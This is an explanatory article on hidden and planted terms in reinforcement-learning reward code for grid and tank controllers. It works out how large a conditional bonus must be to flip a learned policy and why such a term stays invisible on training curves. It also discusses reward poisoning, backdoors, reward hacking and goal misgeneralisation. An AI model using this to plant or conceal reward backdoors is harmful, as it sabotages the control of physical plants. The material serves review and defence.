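# Hidden terms in reward code for learned controllers

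## How reward code trains a controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Researchers use it to train controllers, which are programs that read measurements from a physical system and choose what to do next, such as which line to reconnect in a power grid or when to charge a data centre's batteries. Designers write the reward as ordinary code instead of writing the controller's rule by hand, and a training algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

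A few dozen lines of reward code can therefore strongly affect how a controller behaves. A *hidden term* is a component of that code that applies only in certain states and that the people who approve the code do not know about. It can change how the trained controller behaves in those states while everyday performance looks almost unchanged.

### States, actions and return

At each time step, the controller observes a *state* s, which describes the system at that moment, and takes an *action* a. In a power grid, the state might include the output of every generator, the demand at every load and the loading of every line, and an action might reconnect a line. The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), given by the *transition function*, and the *reward function* returns a number r(s, a). The controller is a trained *policy* π, a rule that maps each state to an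 action. If the rule involves chance, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a controller that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At γ = 0.99, the same rewards give a return of 100.

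The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state onwards under a policy, and the *action value* Q gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

An optimal policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state, so that V(s) = max Q(s, a) over the available actions. These are the standard definitions, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, give them in their survey of learned grid controllers. One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The *action gap* is how much more return the best action in a state brings than another action there:

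gap(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a), with V and Q taken for the optimal policy.

A large gap between two actions means that the choice matters a lot to the return. When the gap is tiny, a small change to the reward can reverse the order of the two actions.

The algorithm usually starts without knowing the transition function and has to estimate these values from experience. A basic update takes the old estimate for a state and moves it a fraction k of the way towards what has just happened:

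V(s) ← V(s) + k · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The reward enters here as a single number, r. Everything the designers wanted from the controller has to reach it through r, as does anything unwanted that they left in the code.

### What the code looks like

Most control tasks involve several aims at once, and the usual way to handle them is a weighted sum. Here is a toy reward for a heating controller:

```
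def reward(temp, target, power_kw, valve_move):
    comfort = -abs(temp - target)
    energy  = -power_kw
    wear    = -abs(valve_move)
    return 1.0*comfort + 0.2*energy + 0.05*wear
```

Each line before the last computes a *reward term*. With the room 1.5 degrees too cold, the heater drawing 2 kW and the valve having moved by 0.4, the step scores −1.5 − 0.4 − 0.02 = −1.92. The weights set how the terms trade off, so this controller will use up to 5 kW for a step to remove one degree of error during that step. The designer picked the weights 1.0 and 0.2 rather than measuring that trade-off, and probably adjusted them after seeing the results.

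Real reward code has the same structure. Grid2Op is an open-source power-grid simulator published by RTE, the French transmission operator. Grid2Op's *Reward* documentation describes a reward as a Python class with one main method, which the simulator calls at every step. The method takes the controller's action, the whole environment object, and four flags, including whether the power-flow calculation failed and whether the action was illegal, and returns one number. Because the method can read the environment object, a reward may depend on quantities that the policy never observes. Users can swap one reward for another by changing a single argument in the line that creates the environment.

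Conditions are routine in such code. The developers' own example of a custom reward uses an `if` to return the minimum value when the simulation has failed. Van der Sar and colleagues found a reward in several competition entries that depends on ρ, the load of the busiest line as a fraction of its limit. The reward is 2 − ρ when ρ is below 0.95 and 2 − 2ρ otherwise, so it drops from about 1.05 to 0.10 at the threshold. This drop is deliberate and visible in the code, and is meant to make the controller act before a line overloads.

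Teams also differ widely on how large reward terms should be. For a blackout, one entry in the survey deducts 1 and another deducts 200, though their rewards have different scales. Other designers let the user choose. SustainDC's *Custom Reward Functions*, a documentation page for a data-centre control benchmark, describes a reward for each of three cooperating agents, with weight η on the agent's own result and (1 − η)/2 on each of the other two. Users can also put their own rewards in one named file.

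### The reward in RL2Grid

A fuller example comes from Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that they built on Grid2Op together with grid operators. The controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, in steps of five minutes. In some tasks it acts on the topology, switching lines and moving equipment between the connection points inside a substation. In others it redispatches, which means changing how much power the generators produce. The reward at each step is

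R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

with these components:

| Term | What it scores | Range | Weight, topology | Weight, redispatching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_survive | a positive constant for each step that the grid stays up, normalised by episode length | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| R_overload | spare capacity on the lines; negative for overloads, with a fixed penalty for disconnected lines | −1 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
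| R_cost | the cost of redispatching and of energy losses | −1 to 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Marchesini and colleagues chose the weights by grid search, trying 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each and keeping the values that performed best. They chose the discount factor (0.9) the same way. With the chosen weights, a cost term worse by 0.1 cancels an overload term better by 0.2 in the redispatching tasks.

The weights have no justification beyond the search that chose them. A follow-up, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), reused the same three terms for topology tasks with several controllers, searched again over 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and settled on 1.0 for all three, with a discount of 0.99. A reader who sees β = 0.3 in a file cannot tell from the number alone whether it is right. In a *reward search*, a language model writes the candidate rewards, and the loop of training and selection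 stays much the same.

The follow-up's appendix also contains a formula that doesn't match its description. The text describes the overload term as penalising overloads and rewarding spare capacity. But the printed formula, leaving out a small constant in the denominator, adds max(0, (flow − limit)/limit) for each line and subtracts 1 for each disconnected line. As printed, it gives no reward for spare capacity and a larger reward the further a line exceeds its limit. This is most likely a typesetting error, because the trained controllers on the 14-substation grid kept wide margins on their lines, which would be surprising if they had been rewarded for overloading them.

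### Reward and task metric

RL2Grid trains its controllers on R but ranks them by survival rate, the fraction of the month for which the grid keeps operating. A score like this, separate from the reward, is called a *task metric*. The difference between R and the task metric is easy to see in RL2Grid, because R_survive, the term closest to the metric, has the smallest weight in the sum.

A controller can be trained directly on the metric. Grid2Op offers a reward that is zero until the end of an episode and then equals the fraction of steps completed. But Van der Sar and colleagues point out that with terminal rewards alone, it can take many episodes before the value estimates reflect the long-term outcome. Designers therefore add terms that give feedback at every step. These terms are guesses about what leads to a good score, and they make the reward a different function from the score.

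Contest organisers deliberately keep the training reward separate from the score. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which RTE launched in 2019, entrants may change the training reward as they like, but the organisers compute the score under a reserved name and their scoring function erases any attempt to alter it. One such score is a weighted sum of four operating costs: energy losses, redispatching, storage and curtailment of renewable generation. The developers of Grid2Op wrote it as a reward class for convenience, but warned that it "**must not** serve as a reward", because training would increase these costs, which a good controller keeps low.

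A task metric can also miss safety violations. On the smallest RL2Grid grid, with 14 substations, the training algorithm PPO reached a survival rate of 0.74 on its own and 0.99 with a simple added rule that does nothing while every line is below 95% of capacity. Yet the agents trained without explicit safety constraints still broke the overload limits, which Marchesini and colleagues found by plotting overloads separately. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports the share of time steps with at least one line above its thermal rating, and a rate of voltage violations, alongside the cumulative reward. For training, the paper combines these violations into a smooth cost, because smooth quantities are easier to learn from than counts. The counts show an approver how often the grid exceeded its physical limits, while the cumulative reward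 alone shows only the sum of the terms the designers coded.

### What is left after training

The update rule above uses the reward r, but the trained controller chooses actions without it. To run the controller, an operator needs only the policy, usually a neural network, and the code that prepares its inputs. The reward code therefore tends to stay in the training repository, with the simulator and the logs, unless someone asks for it.

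Other parts of the training setup are also discarded after training. PPO learns a value estimate alongside its policy but needs only the policy in operation. DQN, another algorithm in RL2Grid, is a partial exception. Its network outputs a Q-value for every action, so the deployed network still estimates return in the units of the discarded reward.

Some teams in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues had not documented their reward functions, even though the competitions were open and no one was trying to conceal anything. The surveyors recovered what they could from public source code and left out of their comparison any entries whose reward they could not determine.

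Two terms from security research concern what an approver can no longer see at this point. *Reward poisoning* means altering the rewards a learner receives so that it learns a policy the attacker chose. A *backdoor* is behaviour built into a model that appears only under a particular condition.

### A tank with two states

A power grid is too large for exact sums, so the worked example from here on is a water tank with two states, "normal" and "high". A run may begin in either. In "normal" each step pays 1 and the tank stays normal whatever the controller does. In "high" each step pays 1 − p, where p is a small penalty that everyone knows about, and the controller has two actions: "drain" returns the tank to normal, and "wait" leaves it high. The discount is 0.9 and p is 0.05. The reward code is short:

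```
def tank_reward(state):
    reward = 1.0
    if state == "high":
        reward = reward - 0.05
    return reward
```

In the normal state, the controller receives a reward of 1 and is still in that state one step later, so V(normal) = 1 + 0.9 · V(normal), which gives V(normal) = 10.

Draining a high tank pays 0.95 now and leads to the normal state:

Q(high, drain) = 0.95 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.95

Waiting also pays 0.95 now but leaves the tank high, and its value depends on what the controller does next. Assume that it then drains, so that V(high) = 9.95:

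Q(high, wait) = 0.95 + 0.9 · 9.95 = 9.905

Draining is better, which confirms the assumption. Waiting forever would collect 0.95 at every step, for a return of 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, so it is not optimal either. The action gap is 9.95 − 9.905 = 0.045.

The gap equals the discounted penalty, γp = 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045, because both actions earn the same reward in the current step and draining avoids one penalty in the next. The designers want the tank to drain, but this gap is the only incentive the reward gives for it, and it is less than half a percent of a return of about 10.

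Even in this small system, policies with similar returns can score very differently on the task metric. Suppose the metric is the share of steps the tank spends in the normal state, over 100-step runs that begin in the high state. The policy that drains at once scores 99% and the policy that always waits scores 0%, although their returns, 9.95 and 9.5, differ by less than 5%. If every test run begins in the normal state, both policies score 100%, because they differ only in the high state and a normal tank never becomes high.

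## What counts as a hidden reward term

Suppose someone adds two lines to the tank's reward code, so that waiting in a high tank earns a bonus of 0.06:

```
def tank_reward(state, action):
    reward = 1.0
    if state == "high":
        reward = reward - 0.05
        if action == "wait":
            reward = reward + 0.06
    return reward
```

The reward for waiting is now 1.01 per step. A controller that waits forever collects 1.01/0.1 = 10.1, while one that drains the tank still collects 9.95, so training favours a controller that leaves the tank high. Nothing changes in the normal state.

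Whether the new lines are a *hidden term* depends on three conditions:

- The term applies only in some states (the *trigger states*).
- It changes what the policy learns there.
- The people who approve the reward do not know about it.

A *planted term* is a hidden term that someone inserted on purpose.

### When one condition fails

A term that applies in every state affects the controller's behavior everywhere. If someone types 0.5 instead of 0.2 as the energy weight in the heating controller, the controller will use at most 2 kW, rather than 5 kW, to remove one degree of error, and the room will be too cold on any cold day. The approvers may not know about the mistake, but it is an ordinary wrong setting that routine tests can find. Even an energy penalty is zero whenever the heater is off, so whether a term counts as conditional is a matter of degree and depends on how rarely ordinary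 operation reaches the states that trigger it. A term can be conditional without an `if` in the code. For example, `max(0, level - 0.9)` is zero until the level passes 0.9.

A term may also be too small to matter. With a bonus of 0.01 instead of 0.06, waiting forever would earn 9.6, still less than 9.95, so the controller would drain the tank. The bonus would then be a stray line that somebody should delete, but it is harmless only because of the rest of the reward. If a later edit cut the penalty for a high tank from 0.05 to 0.005, draining would earn 9.995 and waiting 10.05, so the controller would wait and the bonus would become a hidden term.

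A conditional term is not hidden if the approvers know about it. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot in Gymnasium, an open-source collection of training environments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation page, the robot earns a `healthy_reward` of 1 for every step on which its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres high. This strong incentive applies only in certain states, but it is not hidden, because the documentation lists it with its default value.

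The same line of reward code can be hidden from a plant's safety officer and familiar to the vendor's engineers. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, deal with this by describing a system from several points of view, including what the developer has in mind, what the system actually does and what the user expects. In these terms, a hidden reward term is part of the actual reward but not of the reward the approvers expect. If the developer also had it in mind, it is planted.

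### Code, curves and tests

People can look for a term in the reward code, the training curves, or tests of the finished policy. A term that is obvious in one can be invisible in the others.

Anyone who reads the tank function will see the bonus of 0.06, but it is practically invisible on a training curve, which plots the return during training. If one run in a hundred begins with a high tank, the average return is 10.001 with the bonus and 9.9995 without it, and the approvers normally see only one of these curves. Tests reveal the bonus only if a test run begins with a high tank.

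*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, defines an attack as stealthy if the poisoned policy performs similarly to an unpoisoned one trained with the same algorithm. A hidden reward term that applies in rarely visited states can meet that standard even if nobody tried to conceal it.

A term can also appear in the reward code but have no effect. Ant's reward subtracts a small penalty for contact forces. Users who moved to version 2.0 of MuJoCo, the physics simulator Ant runs on, reported in the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that these forces were zero at every step. The penalty was still in the code, so someone who reviewed only the reward function would have found nothing wrong. The fault was plain in the data, where 84 of the 111 observed values were always zero. The penalty doesn't count as a hidden term, since the robot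 touches the ground nearly all the time.

Plotting each reward term separately makes such faults easier to see, if the logging code is correct. Ant logs its terms separately, but before version 5 the control cost entry sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

### Hard cases

A documented penalty of 10 for every step above an alarm limit isn't hidden, however sharply it changes behaviour. But if the design document sets the limit at 90% of the tank's height and the code sets it at 95%, the approvers don't know that the penalty is missing between 90% and 95%. A simple way to handle such cases is to subtract the reward that the approvers believe training uses from the reward it actually uses, and check whether the difference meets the three conditions. Here the difference is +10 between 90% and 95%, and zero elsewhere.

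The subtraction also works for a missing condition. Until version 5, Ant's code gave the `healthy_reward` even when the robot was unhealthy, so the difference was +1 in unhealthy states. By default an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the extra reward came at most once per episode. Yet the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement reports faster learning after the fix. Faster learning is weaker evidence of a hidden term than a changed policy would be, so this error may not have been one. Still, it remained for years in environments that, by the maintainers' estimate, hundreds if not thousands of papers have used.

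A sign error that applies only near a limit is a clearer case. If the code adds a penalty of size x instead of subtracting it, the reward near the limit is 2x too high. If that changes what the controller does there and nobody has noticed, the error is a hidden term but not a planted one.

A forgotten debugging bonus is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus for keeping the tank level high to check the alarm display, then forgets to remove it before the real training run. The engineer wrote the bonus on purpose but never meant it to shape the controller that the plant would use. "On purpose" in the definition of a planted term should refer to the effect on that controller, so the bonus is hidden but not planted. However, an attacker could give the same explanation. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers explain many backdoors as left-over debug functionality.

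A *curriculum* starts training with an easier or altered version of the task. For example, an early bonus for waiting in a high tank might be used to give the controller experience of high levels, then drop to zero for the last fifth of training. If the controller keeps visiting high tanks after that, it can learn that draining is better, and the bonus has no lasting effect. But the action gap in favour of draining is only 0.045, and a controller that has almost stopped exploring may never learn to drain instead. So whether the bonus counts as a hidden term depends on the policy at the end of training. Approvers who check only the final settings will see a weight of zero in either case.

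A hidden term can come from outside the reward function. Training pipelines often *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Suppose the reward is 1 for an ordinary step and −10 for an overflow, and the pipeline clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1. The overflow reward becomes −1, which is 2 below the ordinary reward instead of 11 below. Clipping has therefore added 9 to the reward in overflow states, and this addition acts as a hidden term if it changes what the controller learns and nobody told the approvers. They won't find it in the reward file, though tests that reach the overflow level might reveal it.

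Normalisation is usually less of a problem. Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Normalising each term separately changes the trade-offs, because the effective weights then differ from those in the file.

Episode termination doesn't fit the definition, although it can do similar damage. The toy heating reward is never positive, and a controller that scores −1.92 at every step has a return of −19.2. If the simulator ends the episode whenever a pipe overheats, the controller may learn to overheat the pipe because doing so prevents further losses. No fixed reward term describes this effect, because ending the episode removes the value of all later steps, γV(s′), which depends on what the policy would have done next. A reviewer should still check termination rules along with the reward.

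### Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and backdoors

Approvers can know every line of a reward function and still misjudge what it rewards. According to Ant's documentation, the code clips each contact force to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, and gives the penalty a weight of 0.0005. With 78 force values, the penalty can never exceed 0.039 per step, however hard the robot hits the ground, while the reward for staying healthy is 1. A designer who counted on this penalty to prevent hard impacts would have an honest but flawed reward.

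The table compares hidden terms with other problems that people easily confuse with them. R is the reward the approvers have in mind.

| Problem | Reward used in training | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden term | R plus the hidden term | The policy learns to collect the hidden term |
| Reward hacking | R | R is a poor measure of what the designers want |
| Goal misgeneralisation | R | The policy learns another aim that matched R during training |
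| Backdoor through the simulator | R | An attacker alters what the policy experiences |
| Backdoor through the weights | R | An attacker edits the finished network |

*Reward hacking* means that a policy scores well on the reward and badly on what the designers wanted. A well-known case is a racing boat that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) for its return under R₂. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

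J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if a change of policy can improve one score and worsen the other. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second result is twice as good for the owner. Being unhackable is a very demanding condition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

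Under this definition, the tank rewards with and without the 0.06 bonus are a hackable pair, because the bonus makes waiting forever score higher than draining.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking only for reasonable training rewards. They point out that training on −R, the negative of the true reward R, would produce a terrible policy, but arguably not through reward hacking, because −R was never a sensible stand-in for R. They therefore require the training reward to correlate with R over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Given that correlation, hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the training reward earns less true reward than the base policy.

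The tank bonus also meets this definition. If the base policy drains a high tank immediately, it never waits in the high state and never receives the bonus, so the two rewards agree perfectly on everything it does. But the policy that maximises the reward with the bonus has a true return of 9.5, compared with 9.95 for the base policy. A sign error near a limit can also pass the correlation test if the base policy rarely goes near that limit, but a reversal of the whole reward fails the test.

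The mathematics of reward hacking also covers hidden terms, because it compares two reward functions regardless of what anyone knew about them. In ordinary reward hacking, the approvers knew the reward but misjudged its consequences, whereas with a hidden term they were wrong about the reward itself. The repair for a hidden term is to find and remove it rather than to rethink the objective.

*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues produced a similar effect by changing only the length of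 the training episodes. Their agent gained 1 for each apple it collected, lost 1 whenever a monster hit it, and could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone, when they could have been collecting more apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

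Judged by behaviour alone, this can look just like a hidden term, since the policy acts competently in ordinary states and pursues the wrong thing in unusual ones. More varied training should distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. With a hidden term, more experience of the trigger states should instead strengthen the behaviour, because the code rewards it there.

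An attacker can also install a *backdoor* without changing the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes attacks through a simulator that leave the rewards unchanged, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes one that changes a network's weights after training. Reviewing the reward code cannot reveal either kind of attack. In the attack on the weights, someone has to insert the trigger pattern into the controller's inputs, whereas the trigger states of a hidden term may occur without anyone's intervention, as when a tank fills up.

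Papers use these names loosely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralisation among concepts synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. *TooBadRL* (2025), an attack paper, uses "reward hacking" for the attacker's change to the reward. That is reward poisoning, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning.

### Does intent belong in the definition?

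Security researchers disagree about whether a backdoor has to be intentional. Thomas and Francillon define one as an intentional construct that the implementer knows about and the end user does not. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposed that a mechanism must meet three criteria to count as one, namely intent, consent and access.

The best reason to include intent in the definition is that the right response depends on it. After an honest sign error, a team corrects the line, retrains the controller and perhaps adds a test. After a planted term, the team also has to find out who wrote the line, what else that person changed and which other plants use the code, and it may have to preserve evidence. Accountability also differs. Thomas and Francillon examined eleven real backdoors and concluded that the implementers should be held accountable for all of them.

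The argument for ignoring intent is that the code and the policy are the same whether a hidden term is deliberate or accidental. An overflowing tank does as much damage if the cause is a typing error as if it is sabotage, and a reviewer usually has only the file to go on. Thomas and Francillon themselves accept that some deliberate backdoors are technically indistinguishable from accidental flaws. *Differential Property Monitoring for Backdoor Detection* (Brechelmacher, Ničković and colleagues, 2025) treats intent as a forensic and legal issue and defines backdoors by what a program does. Even this proved difficult, as the paper's first formal rule, which required a completed login before any session, missed a famous backdoor in the Linux utility xz because the attacker's commands ran before the login had finished.

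Intent is probably even harder to establish for reward code than for ordinary software. Thomas and Francillon treat a backdoor as intentional whenever an explicit condition in the program leads to it. This makes sense for a hard-coded password that bypasses the login, which has hardly any innocent explanation. But many explicit conditions in reward code do have one, such as the drop at 95% line load in the grid competitions. An `if` that pays a bonus near a limit could be sabotage, leftover code or a misunderstanding of the physics, and reviewers can seldom tell which from the line alone.

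For these reasons, it works better to define "hidden term" without reference to intent and to use "planted term" only for deliberate cases. A reviewer can then report a hidden term without accusing anyone, and can wait for evidence such as the version history before making an accusation. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot security, makes a similar choice by using "risk" for both accidents and attacks and "attack" only for adversarial cases. The drawback is that any count of planted terms will probably be too low, because careful sabotage will usually look like a mistake.

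## When an added term changes what the controller learns

A hidden term changes the trained controller when it makes a different action the best one in some state. For the water tank, a few lines of algebra give the exact size at which a bonus does this. That size depends on how strongly the *honest reward*, the one the approvers have in mind, discourages the action.

### The size at which a bonus matters

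Let p be the penalty for a high tank and b the bonus for waiting in one, with the discount still at 0.9. A controller that drains a high tank receives 1 − p once and then 1 at every later step. A controller that waits forever receives 1 − p + b at every step. Their returns from the high state are:

drain: (1 − p) + 0.9 · 10 = 10 − p

wait forever: (1 − p + b)/0.1 = 10 − 10p + 10b

Waiting wins when 10b is more than 9p, which means b > 0.9p. With p = 0.05 the threshold is 0.045. With p = 1 it is 0.9, so the same bonus would have to be twenty times larger. For p = 0.05:

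| Bonus b | Reward per step while waiting | Return from waiting forever | Return from draining | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 9.50 | 9.95 | drain |
| 0.045 | 0.995 | 9.95 | 9.95 | tie |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 9.95 | wait |
| 0.06 | 1.01 | 10.10 | 9.95 | wait |

A bonus of 0.05 cancels the penalty. Without the bonus, a run that begins with a high tank logs 0.95 on the first step and 1.00 from then on. With it, the controller never drains the tank and every step logs 1.00, as in normal operation, so the log looks slightly better than before. The problem shows up only in a log that records each term separately, where −0.05 and +0.05 appear side by side, or in a plot of the tank level.

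The threshold of 0.045 is the action gap that the honest reward gives in the high state, and this is not a coincidence. Take any term that pays only for actions the honest optimal policy never takes. It leaves that policy's own return V(s) as it was, and it raises the value of deviating once from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) + b(s, a). If no single deviation pays, a standard result of dynamic programming rules out gains from longer deviations as well. The honest policy therefore stays optimal as long as, in every state and for every action,

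b(s, a) ≤ gap(s, a)

So the hazards that the honest reward penalises least are the most exposed to a hidden term. Teams can have good reasons for a weak penalty. A large one may outweigh the other aims, and a weak one will be enough to pass the usual tests if the simulator rarely produces the hazard.

A penalty in the code can be much larger than the gap it creates between the values of two actions. Suppose one action leads to an overflow 40 steps later, with a penalty of 10, and another avoids the overflow but is otherwise just as good. At a discount of 0.9, the gap is only 10 · 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.15. At 0.99, it is about 6.7. RL2Grid uses 0.9 and its follow-up uses 0.99, so a reviewer judging how well a grid controller's reward protects against a distant hazard has to check the discount as well as the weights.

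How often a term applies also matters. If the extra term were a penalty for draining instead of a bonus for waiting, it would have to exceed 0.45 before the controller preferred to wait. The controller would incur the penalty once, but it collects the bonus at every step, and at a discount of 0.9 a reward at every step is worth ten times a single reward of the same size. The gap rule doesn't cover the penalty, because the honest policy drains.

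### Terms that change nothing

Some added terms are harmless at any size. The theory of such terms comes from *reward shaping*, which means adding terms that give the learner feedback sooner. Shaping can go wrong, as it did when Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal and it learned to ride in circles to collect that reward. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, this failure motivated a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

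The theorem concerns terms of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, is any fixed, bounded function that gives a number to each state. Adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. The proof follows the added rewards along any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and discounts them in the usual way:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

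The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next one. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only two pieces remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Since γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the piece with γᵀ shrinks to zero as the run goes on, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That number depends on where the run began and on nothing that the controller did. Every policy's return from s₀ moves by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. The action values obey

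Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

and the action gap, a difference between two values in the same state, does not change at all.

For the tank without a bonus, let Φ(normal) = 0 and Φ(high) = 0.5. Draining now earns an extra 0.9 · 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and waiting earns an extra 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. The action values become

Q(high, drain) = 0.95 − 0.5 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.45

Q(high, wait) = 0.95 − 0.05 + 0.9 · 9.45 = 9.405

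Both values have fallen by 0.5, from 9.95 to 9.45 and from 9.905 to 9.405, so the gap between them is still 0.045. On a single step, the added term gives waiting 0.45 more reward, ten times the bonus that would change the decision, but it doesn't change the best policy.

With Φ(high) = −0.5, the signs reverse. Waiting in a high tank now earns an extra 0.05 per step, the same bonus that made the controller wait forever in the table above. The controller still drains, because draining earns an extra 0.5, and the gap is again 0.045. A reviewer who checks only the reward for waiting can't tell the harmless term from the harmful one, because they differ in the reward for draining.

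### Potentials and the systems they cover

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a term depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and does not have the potential form, then adding it changes the optimal policy in at least one system. (The theorem makes an exception for multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which is harmless.) So only the potential form is safe in every plant. The converse does not show that every other term is harmful in a given plant, though people sometimes read it that way.

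The tank's bonus cannot come from a potential, yet a bonus of 0.01 does not change the best policy. A normal step earns no bonus, so −0.1 · Φ(normal) = 0 and Φ(normal) must be 0. Draining earns no bonus either, so Φ(high) must also be 0. Waiting would then have to earn no bonus, but it earns b.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the general condition for an added term to preserve optimal behavior. Every action that is optimal under the honest reward must stay optimal, and every suboptimal action must stay suboptimal. They prove that in any non-trivial environment some terms meet this condition without having the potential form. For the tank's bonus, the condition is b < 0.045.

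A reviewer can confirm that a correctly coded potential term is harmless without knowing anything about the plant, but has to recalculate whether the 0.01 bonus is harmless whenever the weights, the discount or the simulator changes.

### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation in the proof can fail in practice, and an honest shaping term then acts as a hidden term that nobody planted.

If a run stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero, and it depends on the state in which the run stops. The usual remedy, which Bahrpeyma credits to Grześ (2017), is to set Φ to zero in every final state. Suppose the team forgets this in the tank, with Φ(high) = 0.5, and the learner treats the end of the run as final. A controller that waits until the end keeps a leftover reward of 0.5 · 0.9ᵀ and receives extra penalties worth 0.45 · (1 − 0.9ᵀ⁻¹). The leftover reward exceeds the penalties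 when the run has seven steps or fewer, so the controller leaves the tank high in short runs and drains it in longer ones. The shaping line looks correct, and a test with long runs would not reveal the error.

**Potentials that depend on the action.** Some methods use a potential Φ(s, a) to recommend particular actions. The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. With Φ(high, drain) = 0.5 and Φ(high, wait) = 0, the value of draining falls to 9.45 and the value of waiting one step before draining stays at 9.905, so the learner waits even though the designer meant to recommend draining. Wiewiora, who introduced these potentials, found that the method is sound only if the controller adds the potential back to the learned values when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) later proposed a way to turn any reward term into an action-dependent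 potential, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues describe both results in their survey of earlier work.

**Potentials that change during training.** Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials revised during training, provided that each step uses the potential at the time of leaving s for Φ(s) and the potential at the time of reaching s′ for Φ(s′). Many training algorithms store and reuse past steps, which makes this condition easy to break. Suppose the team raises the potential for the high state from 0.5 to 0.6, and the code recomputes Φ(s′) for each stored step but not Φ(s). A stored waiting step now earns 0.9 · 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.04 instead of −0.05, a bonus of 0.09 for waiting, which is twice the action gap. Recomputing both with the same version avoids the error, as Bahrpeyma explains, but the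 reward then changes slightly after each revision.

The theorem concerns the optimal policy, which training may never reach. Wiewiora (2003) showed that for a learner with a table of values, shaping with Φ has the same effect on behaviour as starting the unshaped learner with Φ(s) as its first estimate in each state. With enough experience, these starting estimates stop affecting behaviour, but a short training run can end before then. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning in deep networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

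A guarantee about the optimal policy also doesn't ensure that training will find it. Forbes and colleagues tested three methods with such a guarantee on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are very rare. None of them did better than an exploration bonus with no guarantee, but Forbes and colleagues' own method did. It compares separate value estimates for the task reward and the added reward, and corrects the added reward only where that reward would change which action looks best. It can't protect against a hidden term, because it treats that term as part of the task reward.

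### Trigger states have to occur in training

Even a bonus above the threshold has no effect if the learner never collects it. If every training run begins with the tank at a normal level, the controller never encounters a high level, and its behavior there depends on its starting estimates.

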